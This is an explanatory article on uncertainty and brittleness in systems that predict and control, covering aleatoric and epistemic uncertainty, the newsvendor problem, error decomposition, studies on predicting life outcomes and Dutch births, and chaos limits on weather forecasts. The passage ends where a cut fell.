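# Uncertainty, surprise and brittleness in AI systems that predict and control

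## What does it mean to control something by prediction?

Many machines and organisations act on forecasts. A supermarket orders tomorrow's bread from an estimate of tomorrow's sales. A driver-assistance system brakes because it predicts that a pedestrian will cross the car's path. A welfare office uses a risk score to decide which families to visit first. Each measures the current situation, predicts what comes next, acts on the prediction and measures again. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop because the measured result of one action informs the next.

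The older way to build such a loop is to derive the action from known laws, as when an engineer calculates braking distance from speed and friction. *Data-driven control* instead means choosing actions with a rule or model learned from recorded data. Many real systems combine the two. For example, a car's software may use mechanics to control the brakes and a learned model to predict where a pedestrian will go.

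The loop runs at different speeds in different systems. A shop counts its stock in the evening, forecasts the next day's demand, places an order and counts again a day later. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so its computer has to repeat the cycle many times before the car reaches the crossing. A child-protection office that scores reports of neglect may wait a year or more to learn whether a family it left alone came to harm. The delay matters because the new measurement is needed to correct a bad prediction. A shop that misjudges demand can find out by closing time, but the office may score hundreds more cases with the same faulty method before it discovers the error.

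Actions also affect what anyone can measure afterwards. If a shop stocks 100 loaves and sells out, its till records 100 sales whether 101 people wanted bread or 150 did. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In public services, it is also unclear how well anyone can predict the outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) reports low predictability across a broad range of life outcomes, even with rich data on the same people over many years.

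### Noise, missing knowledge and events outside the model

Suppose a shop sells one perishable product. Daily demand roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100 items and a standard deviation of 20, so it is between 80 and 120 on about two days in three. A *point forecast* for tomorrow is a single value, in this case 100. A *probabilistic forecast* assigns a probability to each possible outcome, in this case the whole curve. Weather services often produce probabilistic forecasts as an *ensemble*, a set of simulated futures whose spread represents the uncertainty.

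Even an owner with years of sales records cannot tell whether tomorrow will bring 85 customers or 115. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice), which remains when someone predicts the outcome as well as the chosen measurements allow. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data, better measurements or a better model could reduce it. An owner who opened a week ago has both. From seven days of sales, the owner can estimate the average only to within about 7.6 items, which raises the standard deviation of the forecast from 20 to about 21.4. After 400 days, it is 20.02. Another ten years of the same records would lower it by at most 0.02.

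However, the floor of 20 holds only for the measurements the owner has chosen. If weather accounted for half the variance in demand, adding a weather report to the records could bring the standard deviation down to about 14. Weytjens (2025), in *Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on machine learning for business, gives the similar example of a die. Someone who knew the force and angle of the throw, the friction of the table and all the other relevant conditions could in theory calculate the result, even though the roll looks like pure chance.

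So the border between the two kinds of uncertainty moves with the information at hand, and specialists disagree on where to draw it. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* illustrates the disagreement with a model that, after training, has only two hypotheses left about a yes-or-no outcome: it always happens, or it never does. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the surviving hypotheses disagree must call it maximal here, while those who measure it by how many hypotheses survive must call it close to zero. Specialists also disagree about models that are too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Some count the resulting error as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it, while others reply that the modeller could choose a better model. Under the definitions given above, the error is epistemic, and anyone who calls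 an uncertainty aleatoric must say which measurements they have in mind.

Some failures don't fit either description well. Weytjens imagines a model trained on thousands of correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, which is then given a photograph of a camel. It labels the camel a cat or a dog, with no sign of doubt. Weytjens treats this as epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable because photographs of camels would have helped. But the model can only answer "cat" or "dog". Another million photographs of cats and dogs would sharpen the distinction between the two without making "camel" a possible answer, because the gap is in what the model can represent.

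A *surprise*, in the technical sense, is an event to which a system's model assigned little or no probability, or which the model could not represent. Whether an event is a surprise depends on the model, so an event can be a surprise under the software's model but familiar to the staff. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record, such as a storm stronger than any recorded on a stretch of coast. A gray swan need not be a surprise, because a model that includes the physics of storms may assign such a storm a sensible probability.

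### How much should the shop order?

Suppose each missed sale costs the shop 9 and each leftover item costs 1. Ordering the average demand, 100, would be a poor choice because the shop would run short on half of all days, and a missed sale costs more than a leftover item.

The right order follows from asking about one more item at a time. Let *p* be the chance that the next item added to the order will sell. Adding it avoids a loss of 9 with probability *p* and causes a loss of 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth adding as long as 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means as long as *p* is above 0.1. The shop should therefore keep adding items until only one chance in ten remains that demand will exceed the order. That point is the 90% quantile of demand. On a normal curve it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean:

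100 + 1.28 × 20 ≈ 126.

On average, leftovers and missed sales together cost the shop about 35 a day if it orders 126 and about 80 a day if it orders 100.

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The general rule is to order at the quantile

cost of a missed sale ÷ (cost of a missed sale + cost of a leftover),

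which they call the *critical fractile*. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the rule to Christmas ornaments that a shop buys at $55, sells at $80 and clears in January at $40. A missed sale costs $25 and a leftover $15, so the shop should stop once the chance of selling the next ornament drops below 15/40, or 0.375. In the note's table of demand, the seventh ornament has a 55% chance of selling and the eighth 25%. The answer is seven. For larger quantities, Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* works the normal case with a mean of 350, a standard deviation of 100 and a critical fractile of about 0.88, and arrives at 469.

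None of these orders can be worked out from the average alone. If the shop's two costs were swapped, the best order under the same forecast would be 74 items instead of 126. The best order is the middle of the curve only when the costs are equal, and in that case a point forecast of 100 would be enough. Control generally needs a probabilistic forecast because mistakes in opposite directions are seldom equally bad. An extreme example is braking for a shadow compared with failing to brake for a child.

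It also needs the probabilities to be right. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The shop can check its forecast by counting the days on which demand passes 126, which should be about one in ten. If it is three in ten, the curve is too narrow or sits too low, and the order is too small.

### The road closes

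Now the council closes the road outside, and demand halves to a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The shop still orders 126 and has about 76 items left over. An owner who knew about the closure would have ordered 63 and lost about 18 a day on average.

The forecast gave no sign of this. Its standard deviation of 20 accurately described days when the road was open, and it may have been perfectly calibrated for those days. Under the old curve, the chance of demand being 50 or less is about 1 in 160 on any given day, and about 1 in 26,000 on both of two given consecutive days if the days are independent. Statisticians call the change a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

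Weytjens shows the same weakness in a standard statistical tool, using invented figures for income and spending on luxury goods. A straight line is fitted to data from 15 people, with a band around it meant to contain 90% of cases. Spending levels off above an income of about €150,000, but nobody in the data earns that much, so the line and its band keep rising. The band's width is calculated from the assumptions behind the line, so it cannot show when one of them is wrong.

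Measuring again should help, since that is what the loop is for, but it may help slowly. Suppose the shop fits a normal curve to its last 100 days of demand. After ten days of closure, the average in its records has dropped from 100 to 95, but mixing closure days with ordinary ones has raised the standard deviation from 20 to about 24. The 90% quantile is therefore still about 126, and the shop places the same order as before the closure.

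Expecting closures in general would not have helped much either. If the owner had allowed for the road being shut at random one day in five, the best single order would have been 123. The shop lacks a measurement of whether the road is open *today* and a model that can use it.

*Brittleness*, or fragility, is a sharp loss of performance when conditions move slightly outside those a system was built for. A halving of demand is not a slight change, so the bad week does not by itself show that the shop is brittle. *Robustness* is acceptable performance across a stated set of disturbances or model errors. *On the complexity of engineered systems and its effect on protocol deployment*, a paper on computer networks, defines robustness only relative to a set of disturbances and up to some limit, and points out that the same system can be robust to one set and fragile to another. The shop's order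 of 126 is robust to ordinary swings in demand but gives no protection against a closed road.

*Resilience* is the ability to keep working, adapt or recover when a disturbance lies outside the stated set. An owner who sees the barriers go up, phones the supplier and sends a van to the other side of town provides some resilience. David Woods (2015), a researcher in resilience engineering, found four meanings of the term in the technical literature. One is a synonym for robustness. Another, the closest to the definition used here, is the opposite of brittleness, a capacity to stretch when surprise challenges a system's boundaries. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) expects the performance of a system with little of this capacity to hold up while demands grow and then to collapse suddenly.

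### Two claims about data and optimisation

An optimist about prediction will say that the shop's troubles come from ignorance, and that enough data would remove the uncertainty. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made the strongest form of this claim in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of it. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". In his view, the path of a single molecule of air is as regular as the orbit of a planet, and the only difference between them is our ignorance. But he wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence.

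Later writers brought the idea closer to practice. Anderson (2008), then editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote in *The End of Theory* that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". He argued mainly that large datasets had made theory unnecessary, and he did not promise certainty. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, suggests in a conversation with James Manyika that "maybe in the limit" a classical computer could simulate or learn most natural systems (Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). His guess is about what computers can model, and it leaves open how precise their forecasts would be.

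Yan and Rahal (2024) give the most careful version of the claim in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They argue that nobody is entitled to call an outcome unpredictable, because "irreducible" error is irreducible only given the information collected. They accept that some outcomes may be truly random, and note that the amount of randomness depends on the question, since predicting *whether* a person will have a child is a different problem from predicting *when*. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but if a poor forecast can always be blamed on data that nobody has yet gathered, no poor forecast can count against the claim. To be testable, the claim must be that error keeps falling towards zero as measurements and models improve, for outcomes that somebody needs to predict.

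The other claim is that rigid optimisation, in which designers tune a system to one description of its conditions and then leave it alone, produces fragility. Its best-known proponents are the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, with their theory of highly optimised tolerance. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998) introduced the theory as an account of systems, in biology as well as engineering, that are efficient and robust to the uncertainties they were designed for, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. This fragility may arise because a design that devotes all its resources to the expected disturbances has none left for the rest. In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle go further and hold that intricate structure and this "robust yet fragile" behaviour are "inevitably intertwined". On that view, better engineering would not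 remove the fragility.

This kind of trade-off has some mathematical support. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives analytical and numerical evidence that networks with linear dynamics (where effects are proportional to causes) cannot have the best performance and the best robustness at once. Writers on ecology make a looser and broader claim. *What Is Resilience?* (Common Dreams, 2013), an article on managing natural systems, attributes most losses of resilience to narrowly focused optimisation, such as an efficiency drive.

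Optimisation itself is less clearly at fault. The shop's order of 126 was the best possible under a calculation that left out the road, and an owner who included the road would get a different answer by the same method. *Optimization and resilience in natural resources management* calls the trade-off between optimisation and resilience "putative", and finds that the best strategy varies considerably with the manager's time horizon.

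## How much prediction error can more data remove?

"More data" can mean more rows, such as extra days of sales or extra people in a survey, or more columns, which are new kinds of measurement on each day or person. Rows and columns reduce different parts of the error, so anyone who expects error to fall towards zero as data accumulate has to say which they mean.

In the shop example, daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. An owner who knew the mean and forecast 100 every day would have an *expected squared error* (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 20² = 400. Estimating the mean from *n* days of sales adds 400/*n* to this error, and more data reduces only that added part.

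Part of that 400 may come from the owner's forecasting method. Suppose demand averages 130 on Saturdays and 95 on the other six days. The overall mean is still 100, but a forecast of 100 is 30 too low on Saturdays and 5 too high on other days, so its squared error from these differences averages 150 over a week. If the till prints the date on every receipt, the owner could remove the 150 by using a separate average for Saturdays. Another year of receipts would not remove it if the owner kept forecasting 100 every day. If the till doesn't record dates, the 150 counts as noise, and the owner needs a new measurement to remove it.

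### Three parts of the error

Statisticians write the general case as *Y* = *f*(*X*) + *ε*. Here *X* stands for the measurements, *f*(*X*) is the average outcome among all cases with those measurements, and *ε* is the noise left over. A fitted model gives a forecast *f̂*(*x*), and its expected squared error, in the notation of EPFL's *Error decomposition*, a page of university course notes, is

(*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*))² + Var(*ε*).

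The two parts add up without a cross term because the noise averages zero whatever the forecast is.

The gap between *f* and *f̂* has two causes. If the model can only draw straight lines and the truth is a curve, even the best straight line will miss the curve in places. The line that someone fits to a limited sample will also differ from that best line. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the first of these gaps persists with infinite data, while the other vanishes if the fitting procedure works perfectly. In practice the split is less clean, since a change in the size of the dataset can also make the fitting procedure more or less stable. As an approximation, though,

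expected squared error = noise given the measurements + error from the model's form + error from a finite sample.

Suppose these come to 0.5 + 0.2 + 100/*n*. The error is then 1.7 with 100 rows, 0.8 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 10,000. The first increase in rows removes 0.9 and the second removes 0.09. Adding more rows after that could remove at most 0.01, because the error never falls below 0.7. A plot of error against the number of rows is a *learning curve*, and this one is almost flat after a few thousand rows.

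Now suppose that adding a new variable lowers the noise from 0.5 to 0.3. The model has more to estimate, so the finite-sample term rises, say to 150/*n*.

| Rows (*n*) | Old measurements: 0.5 + 0.2 + 100/*n* | With the new variable: 0.3 + 0.2 + 150/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.515 |

With 100 rows the new variable makes the forecast worse, and it improves the forecast only above 250 rows. With 1,000 rows it lowers the error to 0.65, which no number of rows could have achieved with the old measurements. A better model form could have removed the 0.2 but not the 0.5.

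An analyst who sees only the total error flatten out near 0.7 cannot tell from the curve how much of it is noise. For this purpose, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes measuring a model's completeness, the share of the *achievable* reduction in error that it has achieved with a given set of features (input variables). If a naive guess has an error of 2.0, the model with 1,000 rows and the old measurements has removed 1.2 of an achievable 1.5, so it is 80% complete. The new variable raises the achievable reduction to 1.7, which lowers the same model's completeness to 71% although its forecasts have not changed. The measure also requires an estimate of the lowest achievable error, and nobody has a good one for most real data.

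### Learning curves where the noise is known

One way around this is to create an artificial dataset in which the noise is known. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, one generator for each class. They used normalizing flows because these let them calculate the exact probability of any image. They then generated new images and used Bayes' rule to calculate the true probability that each one belonged to each class. The best possible classifier gets 0.23% of these generated images wrong.

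They measured error as log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the right answer falls. Log loss also splits into noise and a reducible part. The noise was 0.012 regardless of how many images they used. The reducible error of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, fell from 0.160 with 100 training images to 0.026 with 40,000, which was still about twice the noise. This was about a sixfold reduction with 400 times the data, whereas a 100/*n* term would have shrunk 400-fold.

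The error of a vision transformer, a different kind of network, fell from 0.131 to 0.117 and levelled off at nearly ten times the noise level. On ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the noise level, an engineer could easily mistake such a flat curve for the limit of what anyone can predict. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the stall to a lack of pretraining (earlier training on other images), so the remedy would be to pretrain the model rather than add more data of the same kind.

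The rate at which more data reduces error also varies between similar models. Ten times as many images roughly halved the reducible error of ResNet-18, but the curve fitted for the larger ResNet-50 implies a cut of only about 9%. All of these figures come from synthetic data with three classes, and real photographs may be messier.

The 100/*n* rule does have a basis in theory. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for models whose parameters the data can pin down uniquely. This rate is not guaranteed for networks with far more parameters than they need, which include most modern ones. In the paper's tests on image and language tasks, the estimated uncertainty of such networks still followed regular trends as the datasets grew. (How far a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can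 be trusted is a separate problem.) But even very large datasets typically left too much uncertainty to ignore, so a large dataset does not guarantee that the finite-sample term has gone.

### How much of the "irreducible" error is irreducible?

The 0.5 in the formula is noise *given the measurements*, and Yan and Rahal argue that researchers too often drop the condition. They divide up the gap between a prediction and the truth by replacing one flawed ingredient at a time:

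outcome = current prediction + gain from better features + gain from better outcome data + gain from a better model + chance.

Prediction error can be divided into parts by improving a model in steps and measuring how much error each step removes. The starting model uses the features that researchers happened to record. The first step gives it a perfect set of features, chosen and measured without error. The second corrects mistakes in the recorded outcomes from which the model learned. The third replaces the fitted model with the true relationship. The remaining error comes from chance, and only that part is irreducible in this sense. The division assumes that there is no distribution shift.

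In the numerical example, their point is that the 0.5 may be partly a measurement problem. If a survey records income in broad bands, two households in the same band may have different chances of eviction, and an analyst will see the difference as noise. Exact incomes would remove some of it. Yan and Rahal also mention epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work and which researchers have only recently been able to measure at scale. They add that the size of the chance term depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches, because a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. (Weather forecasts also get worse with distance, for reasons to do with chaos.)

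Whether better measurement could eventually reduce prediction error matters less to someone who has to act now. A welfare office deciding which families to visit this week can use only what it can measure this week, so error that only a future instrument could remove is irreducible for that decision.

Some prediction error would remain even with better data and unlimited rows. *Where Does Prediction Error Come From When the Data Is Perfect?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), considers an analyst who has large random samples from the right population. It distinguishes five sources of error: aleatoric variability, concept-induced inflation, hypothesis class misspecification, asymptotic estimator bias and finite-sample error.

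Three of these are the terms in the formula under longer names, since a "hypothesis class" is the set of models that an analyst allows. Asymptotic estimator bias, in the usual statistical sense, arises when the fitting procedure never settles on the best allowed model, however many rows it has. For example, a procedure that always shrinks its estimates a tenth of the way towards zero will still be a tenth short after a billion rows. Concept-induced inflation presumably covers error that comes from how researchers define what they are predicting. Births and adoptions counted as one event, for instance, may be harder to predict than births alone, because the two have different causes. Both kinds of error would belong with the 0.2 in the formula, as error that extra rows don't reduce but a change of method or definition might.

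### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Social scientists have tested these ideas by measuring how well anyone can predict what will happen to a particular person, which matters to public agencies. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. Its organisers, led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, grit and material hardship, and the organisers scored the predictions against data that were not yet public.

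No team predicted any of the six outcomes very accurately. The best entries were only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables that an expert in the field had picked.

There were three times as many variables as families, so the finite-sample term could have been large. The variables could also have been the wrong ones. To investigate, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had got wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that Lundberg's team found three sources of error. Some variables were too coarse or contained recording mistakes. Others were missing from the survey. For example, one girl whose grades were better than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey did not ask about. Finally, some events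 happened after the last survey interview, so no question at age nine could have captured them.

Better questions could reduce the first two kinds of error but not the last, because the information did not exist when the forecast was due. A later interview would help, but it would turn the task into a shorter-range forecast. The forty interviews show that all three kinds occur, but they are too few to estimate how much of the total error each kind accounts for.

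Emily Cantrell, Salganik and two colleagues went back to the same families for *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, which covers 484 outcomes instead of six. They prepared over 15,000 features from the years up to age nine and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome at age 15. They scored them by *R*², which compares a model's squared error with that of giving everybody the average:

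*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of the average).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, which means a squared error only 3% smaller than that from predicting the average. The score was zero or below for 31% of outcomes.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict. Scores reached 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, and 0.62 for the child's height. But elaborate modelling added little even here. Cantrell and her colleagues also ran a regression on the single best feature for each outcome, and the full procedure's median improvement over this benchmark was 0.01. For height the improvement was 0.29, but a regression on just the child's sex and height percentile at age nine matched the best of the thousands of models.

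On 31% of outcomes, the one-feature regression beat the model that the full procedure had selected, even though the procedure had the one-feature regression among its candidates. Cantrell and her colleagues explain that the sample was too small to identify the best candidate reliably. This is finite-sample error, and the selection would have improved with enough families.

The study used only 2,121 families, half of those available. The other half is reserved for a single final run after peer review. This guards against tuning the method to the data until it looks good, but it also leaves about seven features for every family. The median of 0.03 is therefore good evidence of what standard methods can do with a survey of this size over a six-year gap, but weaker evidence of what would be possible with a million families.

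### Dutch births with four million rows

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), a challenge that came much closer to removing the sample-size problem. Researchers used information up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023.

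The challenge had a survey part and a register part. In the survey part, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 models based on a long-running household panel covering health, values, relationships and plans to have children. Outcomes were known for only 1,382 people in the panel, 987 of them in the training data. In the register part, 12 teams used government registers of income, work, education, housing and family ties for the whole population. They could train on about four million people, with records going back to 1995, but had no medical records and no information on what people wanted.

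The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines two quantities. *Recall* is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. *Precision* is the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which is low if either is low. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, which gives 0.76. The best register model had 55% and 64%, which gives 0.59. Nearly half of the people it picked out did not have a child.

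These two scores are not directly comparable, because 22% of the survey group had a child and only 15% of the register group did. F1 rises when the event is more common, even if the model is no better at telling people apart. The register model identified 64% of people who had a child and wrongly flagged 9% of those who did not. At those rates, among 1,000 people of whom 150 have a child, it would correctly flag 96 and wrongly flag about 77, giving an F1 of 0.59. If 220 have a child, it would correctly flag about 141 and wrongly flag about 70, and F1 would rise to about 0.65.

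Sivak and colleagues therefore made the comparison fairer. When they matched the share of births in the survey data to that in the registers, the best survey model scored 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). This was only slightly above the register model's score, and the difference could be due to chance. They also ran both models on the same survey respondents, and the register model had the larger squared error. The register model did not outperform the survey model in either comparison, even though it used data on four million people rather than about a thousand.

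The learning curves help explain why. When Sivak and colleagues trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 score was 0.50. Training it on roughly 4,000 times as many people raised the score to 0.59, but most of that gain came early, and the improvement beyond about 100,000 people was marginal. The survey model's learning curve also flattened, at around 1,000 people, although the researchers could extend it only to 1,688.

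A regression that used only people's stated intentions to have children, including when they expected to have them, scored 0.64 on the survey data, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed intentions from two of the strongest models, performance dropped substantially, so the other survey answers could not substitute for them. The registers lacked this information, and data on more people did not make up for it. For people who appeared in both sources, adding the register model's prediction to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68.

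The choice of model seems less likely to explain the error. The winning models in both parts were ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method. In the register part, a transformer trained on life histories and a large language model trained on the same histories in ordinary prose both scored 0.57. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and averaging or combining models did not improve the predictions. Different methods that fail on the same people probably lack the same information. But they could also share a weakness, and the teams had limited computing time, so the evidence against a much better model is only suggestive.

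### A ceiling set by biology

Sivak and colleagues also used PreFer to estimate how much of the error was due to chance, which was not possible in either of the American studies. They built a simulated population in which only age, partnership, intention to have a child, and chance affected the outcome. They then trained a model on the first three. Since the model had every relevant fact, its remaining errors could come only from chance, so they used its F1 score as a ceiling.

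In the simulation, couples who want a child try every month, and whether they conceive in a given month is random. A couple with a 5% chance each month has about 27 months in which a conception could still lead to a birth within three years, and the probability of conceiving in none of them is 0.95²⁷, or about one in four. No survey question about their wishes would have revealed whether they would conceive in that time. The simulation also treats as random the differences in fertility between people of the same age, the loss of pregnancies, and contraceptive failure among couples who don't want a child.

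Contraceptive failure is the least certain part of the estimate. If it accounts for 1% of births, the ceiling is an F1 of 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it accounts for all unplanned births, an estimated 17% of births in the Netherlands, the ceilings drop to 0.86 and 0.88. The register models score far below both of their ceilings. The gap is less certain for the survey models, because the organisers tested them on only 395 people. The confidence interval for the best survey model runs from 0.68 to 0.83 and overlaps the interval for the lower ceiling, which starts at 0.81.

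The estimated ceiling could be too low or too high. Genes and exposure to pollution may explain some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck, in which case measuring them would raise the ceiling. But the simulated people are more predictable than real ones. Couples never change their minds or separate, they start trying for a child at once, and nobody without a partner has a child. In the real survey, 12 of 337 partnered women who did not expect another child had one within three years. Sivak and colleagues think these simplifications matter more than the unmeasured differences in fertility, so the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate.

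They take a middle position in the dispute over the word "irreducible". They accept Yan and Rahal's point that better knowledge could, in principle, make some of this luck predictable. But that would require data on events inside cells and on biological conditions that change with each menstrual cycle, and they expect such data to remain unavailable. They conclude that much of this error is irreducible in practice. This claim is more useful than a general statement about predictability because they name the missing measurements, so other researchers can check whether anyone has learned to make them.

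### Do low scores show that lives are unpredictable?

Freiesleben and Zezulka, two philosophers of science, argue that the low scores in the Fragile Families results do not show that the outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They say researchers can draw that conclusion only if two conditions hold. The models must be varied enough and the data plentiful enough for the best model to come close to the best possible one. The low scores must also not be due to missing features or a poor definition of the outcome.

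The Challenge partly met the first condition. Its 160 teams used many methods, but it had few families relative to the number of variables. It did not meet the second condition, as the interviews by Lundberg and colleagues showed. Its sample was also unusual, because the families were poorer and their lives less settled than average, and age 15 is a volatile time. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite studies that made better predictions for other groups. One study of Americans in their forties predicted the logarithm of hourly wages with an *R*² of 0.53, though it poorly predicted total income and whether people had a job. Other researchers have predicted with high accuracy which students will drop out of school.

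After PreFer, a shortage of rows is no longer a plausible explanation for the low scores in predicting births in the Netherlands over three years, at least with the methods the teams tried. Missing measurements are still a plausible explanation. The simulated ceiling is well above what any team achieved with the registers, so it does not support the strong claim that births are inherently unpredictable.

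Freiesleben and Zezulka accept a narrower claim, that with the data typically available, predictions about individual lives are often better than chance but usually not very accurate, especially for young people and marginalised groups. They also point out that misjudging predictability in either direction can do harm. A government that wrongly believes lives are unpredictable may give up on targeted help that would have worked, while one that wrongly believes they are predictable may send money and caseworkers to the wrong families.

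## Does chaos limit forecasts however much data there is?

Weather forecasters have two advantages over anyone who tries to predict births or school grades. They know the physical laws that govern air and water, and satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere continuously. Their forecasts still get worse with every day ahead. As the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained in *Climatic Predictability* (1975), forecasters cannot determine the exact state of the atmosphere from any set of observations, and two nearly identical states will eventually evolve into very different ones. Scientists call this divergence sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and they call a system that has it *chaotic*.

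Suppose a forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.5°C, errors double every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8°C. The error has to double four times, so the forecast lasts eight days. Halving the starting error to 0.25°C adds one more doubling, which buys two more days. In general, if the starting error is *e* and the largest tolerable error is *E*, the forecast lasts

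2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

A 30-day forecast would need a starting error of about 0.00024°C, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the original. No network of thermometers comes near that, but under the formula, enough precision would in principle allow a forecast of any length. The example's two-day doubling time is at the fast end of what Lorenz reported from large computer models of the atmosphere, where errors generally doubled every two to four days.

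### Why finer measurement might stop helping

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the atmosphere may not follow this rule. Air moves on many scales, from gusts and thunderclouds to storms a thousand kilometres wide, and errors grow faster in small features than in large ones. The error in a small feature soon becomes as large as the difference between two states picked at random, which makes a forecast of that feature worthless. The error also spreads to the next larger features.

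Suppose errors need one week to spoil the largest weather patterns after they have spoiled patterns half that size. Suppose also that each step down in size takes half as long as the step above it. A forecaster who measures only the largest patterns gets one week. Measuring the next size down adds half a week, the size below that adds a quarter, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 weeks.

Ten sizes give 1.998 weeks. All the smaller sizes together could add only another 20 minutes, however well anyone measured them.

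The one-half is a simplification. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, show where the real ratio comes from. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller features, and let *E*(*k*) be the kinetic energy of the wind at that wavenumber. The only way to combine the two into a quantity measured in time is

time for errors to grow ∝ 1 / √(*k*³*E*(*k*)).

If the energy falls off as *k*^(−5/3), the time is proportional to *k*^(−2/3). Each halving in size multiplies the time by about 0.63, so the times add up to about 2.7 times the first one. If the energy falls off as *k*^(−3), the time is the same at every size and the sum grows without end. Lorenz therefore expected no limit to forecasts in that case, but when Leung and colleagues simulated it, they still found shrinking times and so a finite limit.

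Lorenz used the −5/3 spectrum to calculate that forecasters could predict features the size of a cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, large storm systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. In 1975 he put the argument in terms of temperature. Even if forecasters measured the large scales perfectly, errors from the small scales would produce large-scale errors of about 1°C after a day or so, and these would then double every three days. On this argument, cutting a 1°C error to a thousandth of a degree would extend the forecast by about one day, rather than the roughly 30 days implied by the doubling rule alone.

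People use *butterfly effect* for any sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Predictability researchers often reserve it for Lorenz's many-scale version, in which smaller initial errors grow faster, and it has that meaning below.

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) describes the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, which is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 spectrum. When large-scale forces drive the flow, that equation produces a −3 spectrum instead. The mismatch may not matter much, because Rotunno and Snyder found that the spectrum affects predictability far more than the choice of equation does. *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* compares the 1969 model with a simpler one from 1963 and cautions against treating either as proof of a universal two-week limit.

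Lorenz's result seems to conflict with a proof about the standard equations of a two-dimensional fluid with viscosity (internal friction). Mathematicians have proved that, in these equations, a small enough starting error keeps the later error below any chosen size for any chosen length of time. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by explaining that viscosity smooths out the very smallest motions, so the series of ever finer scales eventually stops. To benefit from this, a forecaster would have to measure and simulate the air down to those motions, which Leung and colleagues consider practically impossible.

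### The practical limit and the intrinsic limit

The *practical* limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather with the instruments and models they have, while the *intrinsic* limit is how far ahead they could predict it if both were nearly perfect. The familiar two-week figure began as a rough estimate of the intrinsic limit. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study that found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model.

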